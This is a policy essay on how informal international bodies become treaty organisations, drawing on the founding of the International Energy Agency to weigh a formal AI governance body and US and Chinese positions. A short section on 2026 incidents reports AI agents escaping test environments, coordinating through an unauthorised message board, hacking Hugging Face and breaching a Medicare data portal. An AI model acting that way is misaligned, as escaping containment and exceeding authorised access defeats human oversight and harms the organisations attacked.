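### From an oil embargo to a treaty

In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, Arab oil producers cut production and stopped supplying the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. By January the benchmark price of a barrel had risen from $2.59 to $11.65.

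The main importing countries already belonged to a treaty organisation, the OECD, whose council could make binding decisions. Its European members also had a plan for sharing oil in an emergency. Ships and aircraft would get all the fuel they needed. Members would then divide 90 per cent of the remaining oil in proportion to their normal consumption, and a committee would allocate the other 10 per cent to countries in serious difficulty.

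Governments never used the OECD's oil-sharing plan. It left out the United States, Canada and Japan, and it could start only if the OECD's council agreed unanimously. According to the IEA's official history, governments failed to reach unanimity mainly because they lacked information, but also because they trusted the oil market too much and may have feared offending the exporters. Governments and oil companies mostly had to manage on their own. The OECD had a treaty and a permanent staff, but these were of little use without a workable rule that obliged members to share oil.

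US secretary of state Henry Kissinger proposed an "Energy Action Group" in a speech in London on 12 December 1973. Ministers from thirteen countries met in Washington from 11 to 13 February 1974. They discussed options ranging from no new institution to a separate international agency, and left the choice open. But they set up a group to draft a joint programme, and this group became the Energy Coordinating Group.

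France refused to take part. The other twelve countries went ahead, and Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey later joined them. Senior officials met in Brussels from March to November. Some governments had shown interest in only holding further conferences, but the idea won little support because nobody would have run an emergency system between meetings.

The negotiators used a new treaty to create the International Energy Agency and placed it within an existing organisation, the OECD. The OECD's council established the agency as an autonomous body on 15 November 1974. France, Finland and Greece abstained, which under OECD rules let the decision pass without binding them. Sixteen countries signed the treaty three days later, thirteen months after the Arab oil embargo began.

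The governments also applied the treaty provisionally from the day they signed it. It did not enter into force until 19 January 1976, so the agency would otherwise have had to wait fourteen months. Governments negotiating an AI treaty could do the same, if their constitutions allow it.

The OECD gave the International Energy Agency (IEA) premises, legal status and experienced staff. Under the founding decision, which the IEA reproduces, the agency's employees belong to the OECD's secretariat but answer to the agency's own governing bodies. This protected the agency from OECD members that had not joined it. France, for example, could have blocked the decision that created the agency but had no vote in its later work until it joined.

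### What oil-sharing required

Suppose two countries each normally use 100 units of oil a day, and an embargo cuts one country's supply by 30 units. If they share the loss equally, each has 85, so the country that escaped the embargo gives up 15 units while its own drivers queue for petrol. Its government might readily promise this in a quiet year but be tempted to break the promise in an emergency. An informal group could have recorded the promise, but the embargoed country would have had little reason to rely on it.

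The treaty made the promise more reliable. Members had to hold emergency stocks, at first equal to 60 days of net oil imports and later 90, and prepare plans to cut consumption, so they bore some of the cost before anyone needed help. The secretariat would judge when a shortage had reached the level set in the treaty, and sharing could then begin without a unanimous vote, although governments kept some political safeguards. Members would take most decisions by majority, with more votes for larger economies and larger oil users. Oil companies would supply confidential data through a permanent information system.

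Legislators had to approve these duties in advance. Time's *A promising development on the energy front* reported during the negotiations that officials were looking for a way to avoid waiting for every parliament once an emergency had started. The OECD's council alone could have made the programme binding, but the founders wanted a treaty partly because it would commit parliaments as well as ministers.

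The agency's members have taken collective emergency action six times, according to the IEA (2026). The latest and largest was in March 2026, when they agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil after war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

The crisis led governments to act in 1974, and they wanted a treaty because of the sharing system. The rise of a rival, the exporters' organisation OPEC, also persuaded importers that they needed a permanent organisation, although OPEC itself had not imposed the embargo.

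This account comes mostly from the IEA, which has reason to present its founding as necessary. Even so, the second volume of the IEA's *The History of the International Energy Agency* says that the importers' own passive oil policies perhaps contributed more to their vulnerability than weak institutions did.

The Energy Coordinating Group also barely counted as an informal body in Vabulas and Snidal's sense, because it existed to negotiate one set of arrangements. The case is therefore better evidence of how fast governments can write a treaty than of how an established informal body changes. But much carried over from the group to the agency. The group's chairman, the Belgian diplomat Étienne Davignon, led the agency's governing board for its first two years, and many of the same officials attended.

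### Crises that produced informal bodies

The financial crisis of 2008 was at least as urgent as the oil embargo, but governments responded through an informal body, the G20. Its finance ministers and central bank governors had met since 1999, and its leaders first met as a group in November 2008. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation and still has no treaty or secretariat.

National authorities did the most urgent work. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, describes how central banks supplied emergency cash while governments guaranteed or bailed out banks. These authorities already had most of the powers they needed at home. The leaders had to coordinate the measures and reassure markets, which they could do with a meeting and a communiqué. The crisis did lead to the Financial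 Stability Board, but that too has no treaty.

The G7 has a similar history. Its first summit, at Rambouillet in France in 1975, took place a year after the energy agency's founding. The leaders intended it as a single event but found it useful and kept meeting. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* traces how the G7, the G20 and the BRICS went from managing crises to dealing with many continuing problems, still without permanent secretariats.

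The Proliferation Security Initiative began in 2003 as an American response to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. E-International Relations lists it among cases in which governments created a new kind of body instead of giving the problem to an existing treaty organisation. Vabulas and Snidal report that its membership has since grown sevenfold and that it has organised significant seizures of weapons shipments. If one participant stays out of an operation, the others can often go ahead, and they have made no concessions in return for its help.

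These cases suggest that informal bodies suit governments that want to act quickly and at the same time, and that have their own reasons to do so. A treaty seems more useful when one government has to make a sacrifice for the others and needs to know that they would do the same.

The timing fits this distinction. The embargo that prompted the energy treaty had ended by the time governments signed it, and they wrote the treaty to deal with the next crisis. A crisis is therefore more likely to produce a treaty if governments expect it to happen again and think they will need each other's help.

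AI could create both needs. If an AI agent is breaking into computer systems around the world, governments need to warn each other within hours, and an agreed list of contacts may be enough. But a contact list would be almost useless if each government would halt its companies' most dangerous training runs only when the others did the same.

### The causes compared

The table compares the bodies that formalised, fully or in part, with the two that stayed informal. "Yes" means a cause was clearly present, "partly" means it was weak or disputed, and a dash means there is little sign of it. The entries are judgements, because governments rarely give a single reason for what they do.

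| Body and date of change | Crisis | Task needing legal authority | Shift in power among members | More members | Rival body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, 1974 | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | Treaty organisation |
| World Tourism Organization, 1975 | – | Partly | – | Yes | – | Treaty organisation |
| World Trade Organization, 1995 | – | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Treaty organisation |
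| Shanghai Cooperation Organization, 2002–03 | – | Partly | – | Partly | – | Treaty organisation |
| ASEAN charter, 2007–08 | – | Partly | – | Yes | – | Treaty organisation |
| OSCE, 1990s | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Staff but no treaty |
| Financial Stability Board, 2009–13 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | Swiss association |
| Financial Action Task Force, 2019 | – | – | – | Yes | – | Permanent mandate |
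| Global Partnership on AI, 2024 | – | – | – | Yes | Partly | Merged into the OECD's work |
| G20 leaders, 2008 | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | Still informal |
| Proliferation Security Initiative, 2003 | Partly | – | – | Yes | – | Still informal |

In all five cases that ended in a treaty organisation, a task that needed legal authority played at least some part in the change. A crisis clearly set off only one of the five. Such a task is not always enough, as the OSCE shows. It sends staff into dangerous places where they need legal protection, but a few governments have kept it from getting a treaty.

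Growth in membership is a poor predictor of formalization because most of the bodies grew, whether or not they later became formal. Growth may still add to the pressure for staff. Shifts in power changed which countries took part in the G20, and the end of the Cold War helped the OSCE gain a secretariat, but neither body gained a treaty.

There is little evidence on whether a rival prompts the change from informal to formal. OPEC helped push oil importers into a formal organisation. China's new AI organisation gives the informal AI bodies a formal rival, but by early December 2026 none of those bodies had responded by seeking its own treaty.

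Eleven well-known cases cannot settle the matter. In hindsight, a need for legal authority is also easier to see where governments signed a treaty than where they never did. A fairer test would be to have experts judge what a body's tasks required without telling them whether it later formalised.

### Whether AI rules have to wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. A crisis could make such progress possible by shortening the time for decisions and weakening the governments and companies that normally block them. They do not want a crisis, and they call preparing for one a second-best approach.

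They also accept that many crises fail to produce lasting rules. In their view, success is most likely when a crisis has four features:

- The problem is clear and undeniable.
- It harms all the major powers about equally.
- It occurs in a field where people already trust technical experts.
- Institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

The financial crisis fits well because all the major economies had failing banks, regulators understood how the trouble spread, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were ready to act.

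The WannaCry attack of May 2017 fits less well. The malicious program locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks. But the attack led to little international governance, because no international institution had authority over the problem or a plan for it.

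Wilkinson and colleagues use COVID-19 as their main warning. It officially killed more than 7 million people, and estimates of the true toll are several times higher, but governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization, although a treaty organisation, could not make them cooperate. Governments later adopted a pandemic agreement that Wilkinson and colleagues consider weak on the most important points.

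These cases support the claim that a crisis can help, but not the claim that global rules need one. The paper's three main cases were chosen to show different kinds of response, and none shows whether governments could have agreed without a crisis. Governments founded the IAEA after a speech by Eisenhower, not a nuclear accident, and 29 countries signed China's AI agreement without a disaster to prompt them. A defender of the second claim could reply that the Chinese agreement requires little of its members and that the IAEA's early safeguards were narrow. That claim is more plausible if it applies only to rules that place substantial burdens on the leading AI powers.

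Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises mostly strengthen existing institutions and rarely create new ones, but this is limited evidence about informal bodies. They suggest the network of AI institutes as the best home for international teams that would respond to AI emergencies. The network would need a wider mandate, which an informal decision could provide. They regard a formal organisation for crisis response as a possibility for the future.

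### What followed the AI incidents of 2026

Governments already had several incidents to respond to in 2026. In July a group of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel described the episode in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Fortune, October 2026).

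In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November.

The incidents attracted much political attention. On 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, chaired by France's foreign minister. The Finnish-led appeal for control of frontier AI and the US-China channel for incidents came the same month. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the appeal, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

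None of this had made an informal AI body more formal by early December. The Paris declaration only raised the possibility of a mechanism for incident reports, and no negotiated text was planned for the Bridgetown summit. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework under discussion there, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". At the Security Council, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against any drift towards "global governance", so the incidents had not changed the American position he stated in February.

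It is too early to call this a failure. In early December, only about five months had passed since the Hugging Face attack. At the same point after the oil embargo began, the Energy Coordinating Group had only just started work. But twelve governments had already told their officials to draft a joint programme, and no comparable group had done so for AI.

The incidents also lacked some of the features that Wilkinson and colleagues consider important. The direct harm was limited and unevenly distributed. People could blame one company, whereas in 2008 banks were failing in every major economy. The network of AI institutes had the technical knowledge to help but no mandate to manage an emergency.

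### Hasty and national responses

A worse incident could still push governments toward national measures instead of a formal international body. They can usually pass an emergency law at home faster than they can agree on a treaty, and voters will expect their own government to protect them. A country hit by an attack from a foreign AI system might restrict foreign models, or build up its own military AI, before it considered joint inspections. The Medicare breach has already led Australia to plan tougher controls of its own, according to Information Age.

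Social Cyber's *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis* (2026), a workshop summary, warns that crisis conditions can also weaken accountability and lead to poorly considered decisions. This warning is general and is not evidence about a particular AI rule, but the financial crisis gives it some support. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little say in the new financial rules even though the crisis had hurt them.

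They suggest that governments prepare for a crisis by drafting treaties in advance and agreeing on which AI risks are unacceptable. In 2016, for example, governments agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration, and the process moved faster because a full draft had existed for years. A draft would speed up negotiations, but the crisis would still have to change a government's interests before it accepted inspections it had always opposed.

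### What would confirm or refute the claim

The crisis claim could become impossible to disprove. If an AI disaster produced no treaty, defenders of the claim could say that the disaster was too small or too easy to blame on someone. Researchers should therefore decide before the next serious incident what would count as a large enough crisis and how much time to allow governments to respond.

The four features could serve as the definition. Suppose an AI failure shut down payment systems in the United States, China and Europe, and experts quickly agreed on the cause. The claim would gain support if governments that had rejected binding rules opened treaty talks within about a year and gave the incident as their reason. The evidence would be stronger if they accepted demanding duties, such as inspections, and stronger still if governments had made no progress on those duties before the incident.

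If the leading AI powers responded to a disaster with only national laws and more declarations over the following three years, the claim that a crisis makes global rules feasible would look doubtful. The claim that global rules need a crisis would fail if these powers agreed to binding limits with inspections before any disaster. Such an agreement would support the explanation that a body's task prompts it to become formal, especially if the powers said they could not rely on each other's promises without a treaty.

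## Whether the United States and China would accept a formal AI body

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but neither had accepted any binding limit on it. No organisation could verify a worldwide limit on frontier AI without both of them, because they have most of the computing power. China has joined a formal AI body that imposes few obligations on its members. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, although American law provides several ways to accept it.

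### How the United States could join

The president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. Congress can instead approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law, which takes a simple majority in each house, though opponents in the Senate can usually hold up a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate. The president can also make an agreement alone if existing laws, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers cover its commitments.

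Whether the United States joins an international agreement can depend on whether the president submits it as a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or Congress handles it as ordinary legislation, which needs a simple majority. In 1993 the Senate approved NAFTA by 61 votes to 38, which was enough because Congress handled it as legislation. In 2012 the same vote defeated the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities because President Obama had submitted it as a treaty.

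A president acting alone could keep the United States in the network of AI institutes, run an incident channel with China, or join an association under Swiss law, the form the Financial Stability Board takes. But the president could not promise money that Congress had not approved, or give foreign inspectors the right to enter a company's data centre unless American law allowed it. The next president could also cancel any of these arrangements. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 on the president's authority, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

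A law passed by both houses would suit an organisation that tests commercial models. Congress approved WTO membership this way. It could use a single act to approve the agreement, fund the American contribution and require developers to admit evaluators. The requirement on developers would need legislation in any case.

Limits on military AI would need Congress too. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or new legislation for any militarily significant limit on American forces or weapons. The Senate has approved intrusive inspections before, voting 74 to 26 in 1997 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. But senators insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis, and Congress later let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. An AI treaty would probably attract similar conditions, such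 as a ban on taking model weights abroad, and China could demand the same exceptions.

None of these routes guarantees that the United States will stay. The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, and President Trump ordered a withdrawal from it in January 2026. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a president can leave a treaty without the Senate's consent.

### What the American government has said and done

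The clearest official US statement is still Michael Kratsios's rejection of global AI governance in February 2026. Domestic policy is consistent with it. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. The administration is therefore unlikely to promise other countries that it will impose such requirements on American companies.

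The United States already has some of what it would need for a stricter policy, though. The order sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and the American AI institute has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Congress could require developers to give access for testing without building a testing system from scratch.

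On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawals from 66 international bodies, 31 of which belong to the UN system. The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect the same month. The list of 66 includes the climate convention, the International Law Commission and the Global Forum on Migration and Development. The Global Forum is an informal body, so informality did not protect it from a president who disliked it. But the list leaves out the IAEA and the ITU, which suggests that the administration judges treaty organisations by what they do rather than rejecting them all.

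The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, three days before China proposed its AI organisation in Shanghai. The plan criticised international bodies for burdensome AI rules and for giving in to Chinese influence, and promised to counter that influence. This administration therefore seems very unlikely to join a body that China hosts.

The United States has been more willing to create groups of its own. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. According to Tanner and colleagues, its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026, and 34 countries joined the United States in a separate statement favouring growth in AI. The State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for projects such as a system to speed chip shipments through customs,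 starting with a pilot in Panama. The United States is therefore willing to organise and pay for international cooperation on AI, but so far it has done so without binding its own developers.

### What China has said and done

China's official position is much more favorable to international institutions. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government supported discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed exclusive groups and called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI.

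China then founded its own organisation outside the UN. Xinhua reports that Xi presented it as an answer to the "call of the Global South". Chinese officials see no conflict between the organisation and the UN, because supporting the UN is one of the organisation's tasks. But China can shape the agenda in Shanghai in a way it could not in the General Assembly, and backing both bodies might become difficult if the UN proposed rules that China disliked.

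Neither the 2023 initiative nor the published tasks of the Shanghai organisation provides for foreign inspectors. The initiative calls for testing based on a system's level of risk and respect for national sovereignty. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and capacity for evaluating models. This is an offer of joint testing, similar to what the network of AI institutes does.

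China's record in arms control is a better guide to what it might accept. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspections apply to all members. It also lets the IAEA inspect some civilian nuclear sites, but as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it chooses which sites to offer. The United States has a similar privilege. If the two countries copied the nuclear arrangement for AI, they could keep inspectors out of their most sensitive laboratories, which other governments would most want to check.

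Chinese commentators also suspect the motives behind safety talks. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. American chip controls make this fear understandable. Beijing would see a limit on computing power very differently from Washington if both countries stopped building while the United States kept its existing lead.

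### What Trump and Xi put in writing

After Trump visited China in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The details came in September, when Xi went to Washington.

On the day he met Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, in a statement quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi did not seem to agree. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control.

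Each government then published its own list of results. The Chinese list, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI in three sentences. They describe a dialogue about "risks and benefits", with a meeting due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet contains the same commitments but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

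These texts set up a procedure but do not limit either country's AI. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But regular contact between officials can matter even when leaders sign little. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

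The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in major military action that uses AI. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

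*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the official Chinese account of the meeting, which is vaguer. Xi says in it that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention a military agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how one would work.

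In November 2024, by contrast, both governments affirmed in their written accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more weapons, but it has less standing because it rests on one official's interview, and a government could deny having agreed to it.

### Depth against participation

Negotiators could probably get the United States and China to sign a treaty that required almost nothing of them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom call an agreement deep if it makes states do something very different from what they would have done without it. A limit on training runs, checked by inspectors, is deep in this sense, while a promise to discuss AI risks once a year is shallow. The more countries that have to agree, the shallower the agreement tends to be,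 because the most reluctant ones have to accept it too.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues for starting with a small group of states that want deep cooperation. In its model, states differ in how much cooperation they want and decide together how far to go. If all of them join at the start, the reluctant members limit cooperation and can keep limiting it later. If the keenest states found the organisation, they can set demanding rules first and admit others once those states are willing to accept them. The organisation may end up with nearly the same members as if everyone had joined at the start, but with much more demanding rules.

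The argument counts against the view that members can start on easy terms and adopt more demanding rules later. It is also a reason to worry about the UN Dialogue, which already includes all 193 member states.

Starting with a few countries works best when outsiders lose something by staying out. A country outside a trade agreement pays higher tariffs, so it has a reason to apply, but one outside an AI safety treaty could benefit from other countries' caution while continuing its own research. The founders would need to offer something that only members get, such as access to models, chips or markets.

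### An invented example with four states

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, consider a treaty that limits dangerous AI training and allows inspections. Each would gain some safety and lose some sovereignty. The numbers are invented, and a state with no treaty scores zero.

| State | Gain in safety | Sovereignty cost | Full treaty | Weak treaty | Full treaty, with payments to D | Without D, if D matters little | Without D, if D matters a lot |
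|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | +6 | +1 | +2 | +5 | +1 |
| B | 8 | 4 | +4 | +1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| C | 7 | 5 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| D | 5 | 9 | −4 | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 22 | +8 | +4 | +8 | +9 | −3 |

The full treaty would make the four states better off by 8 points in total. But D would lose 4 points, and if the treaty needs unanimous consent, D can block it, so that no state gains anything.

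The others could remove the inspections to get D to agree. All four states would sign the weak treaty because it gives each of them 1 point, but the total would fall from 8 points to 4. The treaty would still look like a success in a communiqué because all four states had joined.

They could also compensate D for accepting the full treaty, with money, technology, market access or a concession in another dispute. If A gives D 4 points and B gives D 2, D's loss of 4 becomes a gain of 2, and all four states do better than under the weak treaty.

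A, B and C could also go ahead without D. Suppose D has little AI industry, and its absence reduces each of the others' safety by only 1 point. Together they gain 9 points, more than the 6 they would keep after paying D. But if D is a leading AI state, its absence might reduce each of the others' safety by 5 points. B and C would then lose by signing, and the smaller treaty would fail. With these payments, leaving D out is the better choice only if its absence reduces each of the others' safety by less than 2 points.

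The United States and China are both in D's position, except that what each would lose by limiting its AI depends on what the other does. The United States would lose much more if it limited its AI alone than if China did the same. Both governments could therefore refuse to go first and still be willing to act together. A treaty could allow for this by taking effect only after both had ratified it.

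The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 shows the risk of that design. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China. Both signed it in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and China has not ratified it.

Advanced chips are the most obvious inducement the United States could offer China, but it has been restricting them further. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne reports Bessent as saying that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. If China succeeds, American chips will become a weaker inducement each year.

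Some people oppose such a bargain on principle. Thorbecke argues for keeping AI safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that existential risks do not become bargaining chips. Separation makes sense for an incident channel, which should keep working during a trade dispute. It is much harder to apply to a treaty that burdens some states more than others, because the state that gives up the most will want something in return.

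### Whether middle powers could go first

The September 2026 appeal came from countries that do not lead in AI. They could found an organisation without the United States and China, which do. If they wait for those two countries instead, they may wait indefinitely. García Herrero (2026) concludes in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither leading power intends to slow down and that everyone else is outside the conversation.

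Their organisation could examine open-weight models, including Chinese ones, because anyone can download and run them. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the best open-weight models in late 2025 were only about three months behind closed models in some abilities.

An organisation concerned with frontier AI needs access to the most capable closed models, preferably before release. In June 2026 Europeans learned how little control they had over this access. Anthropic gave organisations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. It lifted the order on 1 July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, describe the capability as something a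 private company grants and a foreign government licenses and can revoke.

A treaty among middle powers would not have changed the American order. A contract with Anthropic would not have been enough either, since the company had to obey its own government. If the middle powers had closed their markets to untested models, they would have put pressure on the company, but the American government had made the decision.

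Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that middle powers build frontier models together. A small group of countries would start the project, share its costs and decisions, and admit more members as its institutions matured. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend a similar sequence. Outsiders would have a reason to join, because members would be guaranteed access to the models.

The plan would need a lot of hardware. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States and 231,000 for China. Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the computers behind it to reach about $20 billion. They argue that a partnership could keep up by concentrating on promising methods and on reliability.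 By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

Five planned EU computing centres, with at least 100,000 AI chips each, would narrow the gap, but the partners would still have to buy most of those chips from companies that answer to the American government. They would also have to link data centres in several countries for a single training run, and nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques for this at the largest scale. Building a model would make the partners less dependent on the United States, but it would not let them see what American or Chinese laboratories are doing.

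Middle powers could therefore formalise their own cooperation, and perhaps own a model jointly, but they could not check the models that matter most. Their work might still make a later agreement easier by giving the United States and China tested rules to adopt, although either country could insist on rewriting those rules.

### Decisions that would settle the question

Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text that defined a reportable AI incident, or repeated Bessent's claim about military AI, would show that both governments were willing to be held to a shared commitment. If they issued separate summaries again, that would suggest they still prefer deals they can describe differently at home.

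A law requiring developers to admit evaluators before releasing a frontier model would be strong evidence that the United States would accept a formal body. Without such a law, a president could sign an agreement on testing but could not fully carry it out. Submitting an AI agreement to the Senate would be stronger evidence, since presidents rarely spend effort on a treaty they expect the Senate to reject. Another order cutting off foreign access would be evidence against American acceptance.

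China could show its intentions by letting foreign experts test an unreleased Chinese model, proposing a protocol on inspections for the Shanghai organisation, or seeking a place for a Chinese institute in the network of AI institutes. If it refused inspections that the United States had offered to accept as well, its support for an international institution would look much less meaningful. No American government has made that offer, so China's position is untested.

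Britain's coming G20 presidency will give it a chance to bring the United States and China together. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). If that attempt produces only a declaration, the middle powers will have to decide whether to open treaty talks of their own. An organisation they founded would be more than a forum for outsiders if a leading developer agreed in advance to let it test new models and the developer's government promised not to interfere.

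## The steps from the network of AI institutes to a formal body

The network of AI institutes is probably the informal AI body with the best chance of becoming formal. It has kept the same ten members since 2024, and a permanent organisation could take over its technical work. But it has very little structure of its own. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called it "a gathering of various different entities", and that description still fits.

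The table lists the steps between the present network and a treaty organisation. The members could take them in another order or stop partway. The entries on resistance are judgements based on what each government has said and what it would lose.

| Step | Who decides | What it would allow | Who is likely to resist | Sign that it is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed mandate | Heads of institutes; ministers for anything beyond technical work | Shared tasks with deadlines | The United States, if the mandate goes beyond voluntary guidance | A new mission statement that promises specific results |
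| Membership rules | The ten members, by consensus | New members on known terms | The United States over China; smaller members over weighted votes | An eleventh member joins through a published procedure |
| Permanent secretariat | The members and whoever pays | Daily work, such as maintaining shared tests | The United States | The network hires a director who answers to all members |
| Shared budget | Finance ministries and legislatures | Contracts and projects that last several years | The United States; members with small institutes | Members pay into a common account for several years |
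| Host or legal personality | The host's member states, or the network's members if they form an association | Employing staff, owning equipment, signing contracts | The United States, if the body seeks access to American models | A hosting agreement or articles of association |
| Treaty | Governments and legislatures | Binding duties and rights of inspection | The United States | Governments appoint negotiators and set a date |

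### The mandate

Before the network's first meeting, CSIS called for a mandate and a research agenda, and the members have produced both. The mandate is in their 2024 mission statement. The agenda covered only synthetic content, such as faked images, according to NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024). CSIS also wanted a common approach to testing in the medium term, and the network's July 2026 guidance is a first version of that.

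Adan and colleagues recommended that the network concentrate on evaluations, information sharing and standards. They particularly wanted it to agree on what belongs in a safety framework, the document in which a company sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The network has made the most progress on evaluations. Its 2026 guidance explains how to run a test but doesn't cover what a safety framework should contain.

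Progress on risk has been slower. In November 2024 the members agreed to build a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI. In February 2026 UK AISI's list of open questions still included whether evaluators should use a "risk model", a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. Governments that had not agreed on what test results meant would find it hard to write a treaty requiring developers to act on them.

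The heads of the institutes could promise on their own authority to maintain a common set of tests, but they would need their ministers' approval to take on emergency response or share classified results. The United States would be the most likely to object, because NIST ties American participation to voluntary standards and says the US institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

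### Who could join

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership:

- Core members would be countries with an established institute. They would vote and lead working groups.
- Associate members would be countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning. They would join working groups but not vote.
- Observers would include other governments, universities and companies, which would contribute to particular projects.

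CSIS suggested that candidates should have to show enough expertise to contribute, and that members who contribute more should have more say. The second rule could give one country a great deal of power. In 2024 CSIS put the British institute's budget at about $65 million a year and most of the others at around $10 million. If votes were proportional to those budgets, and there were nine other members at $10 million each, the United Kingdom would have 42 per cent of the votes. The other members would probably insist on a cap on any one country's share.

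A strict test of expertise could also exclude some founders. When CSIS wrote its paper, Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would set up institutes.

The network has not announced tiers or weighted votes. In practice, it already treats some outsiders as observers, since companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting in July 2026.

The tiers were partly a way to include China without giving it a vote. Adan and colleagues suggested that the network could start with Chinese research institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which built a widely used platform for evaluating models. A joint project with a fixed end date would limit the damage if cooperation failed. The United States might still refuse, since one of its stated aims in the network is to counter authoritarian influence. China also has less reason to accept a seat without a vote now that it has founded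 its own organisation.

### Staff and money

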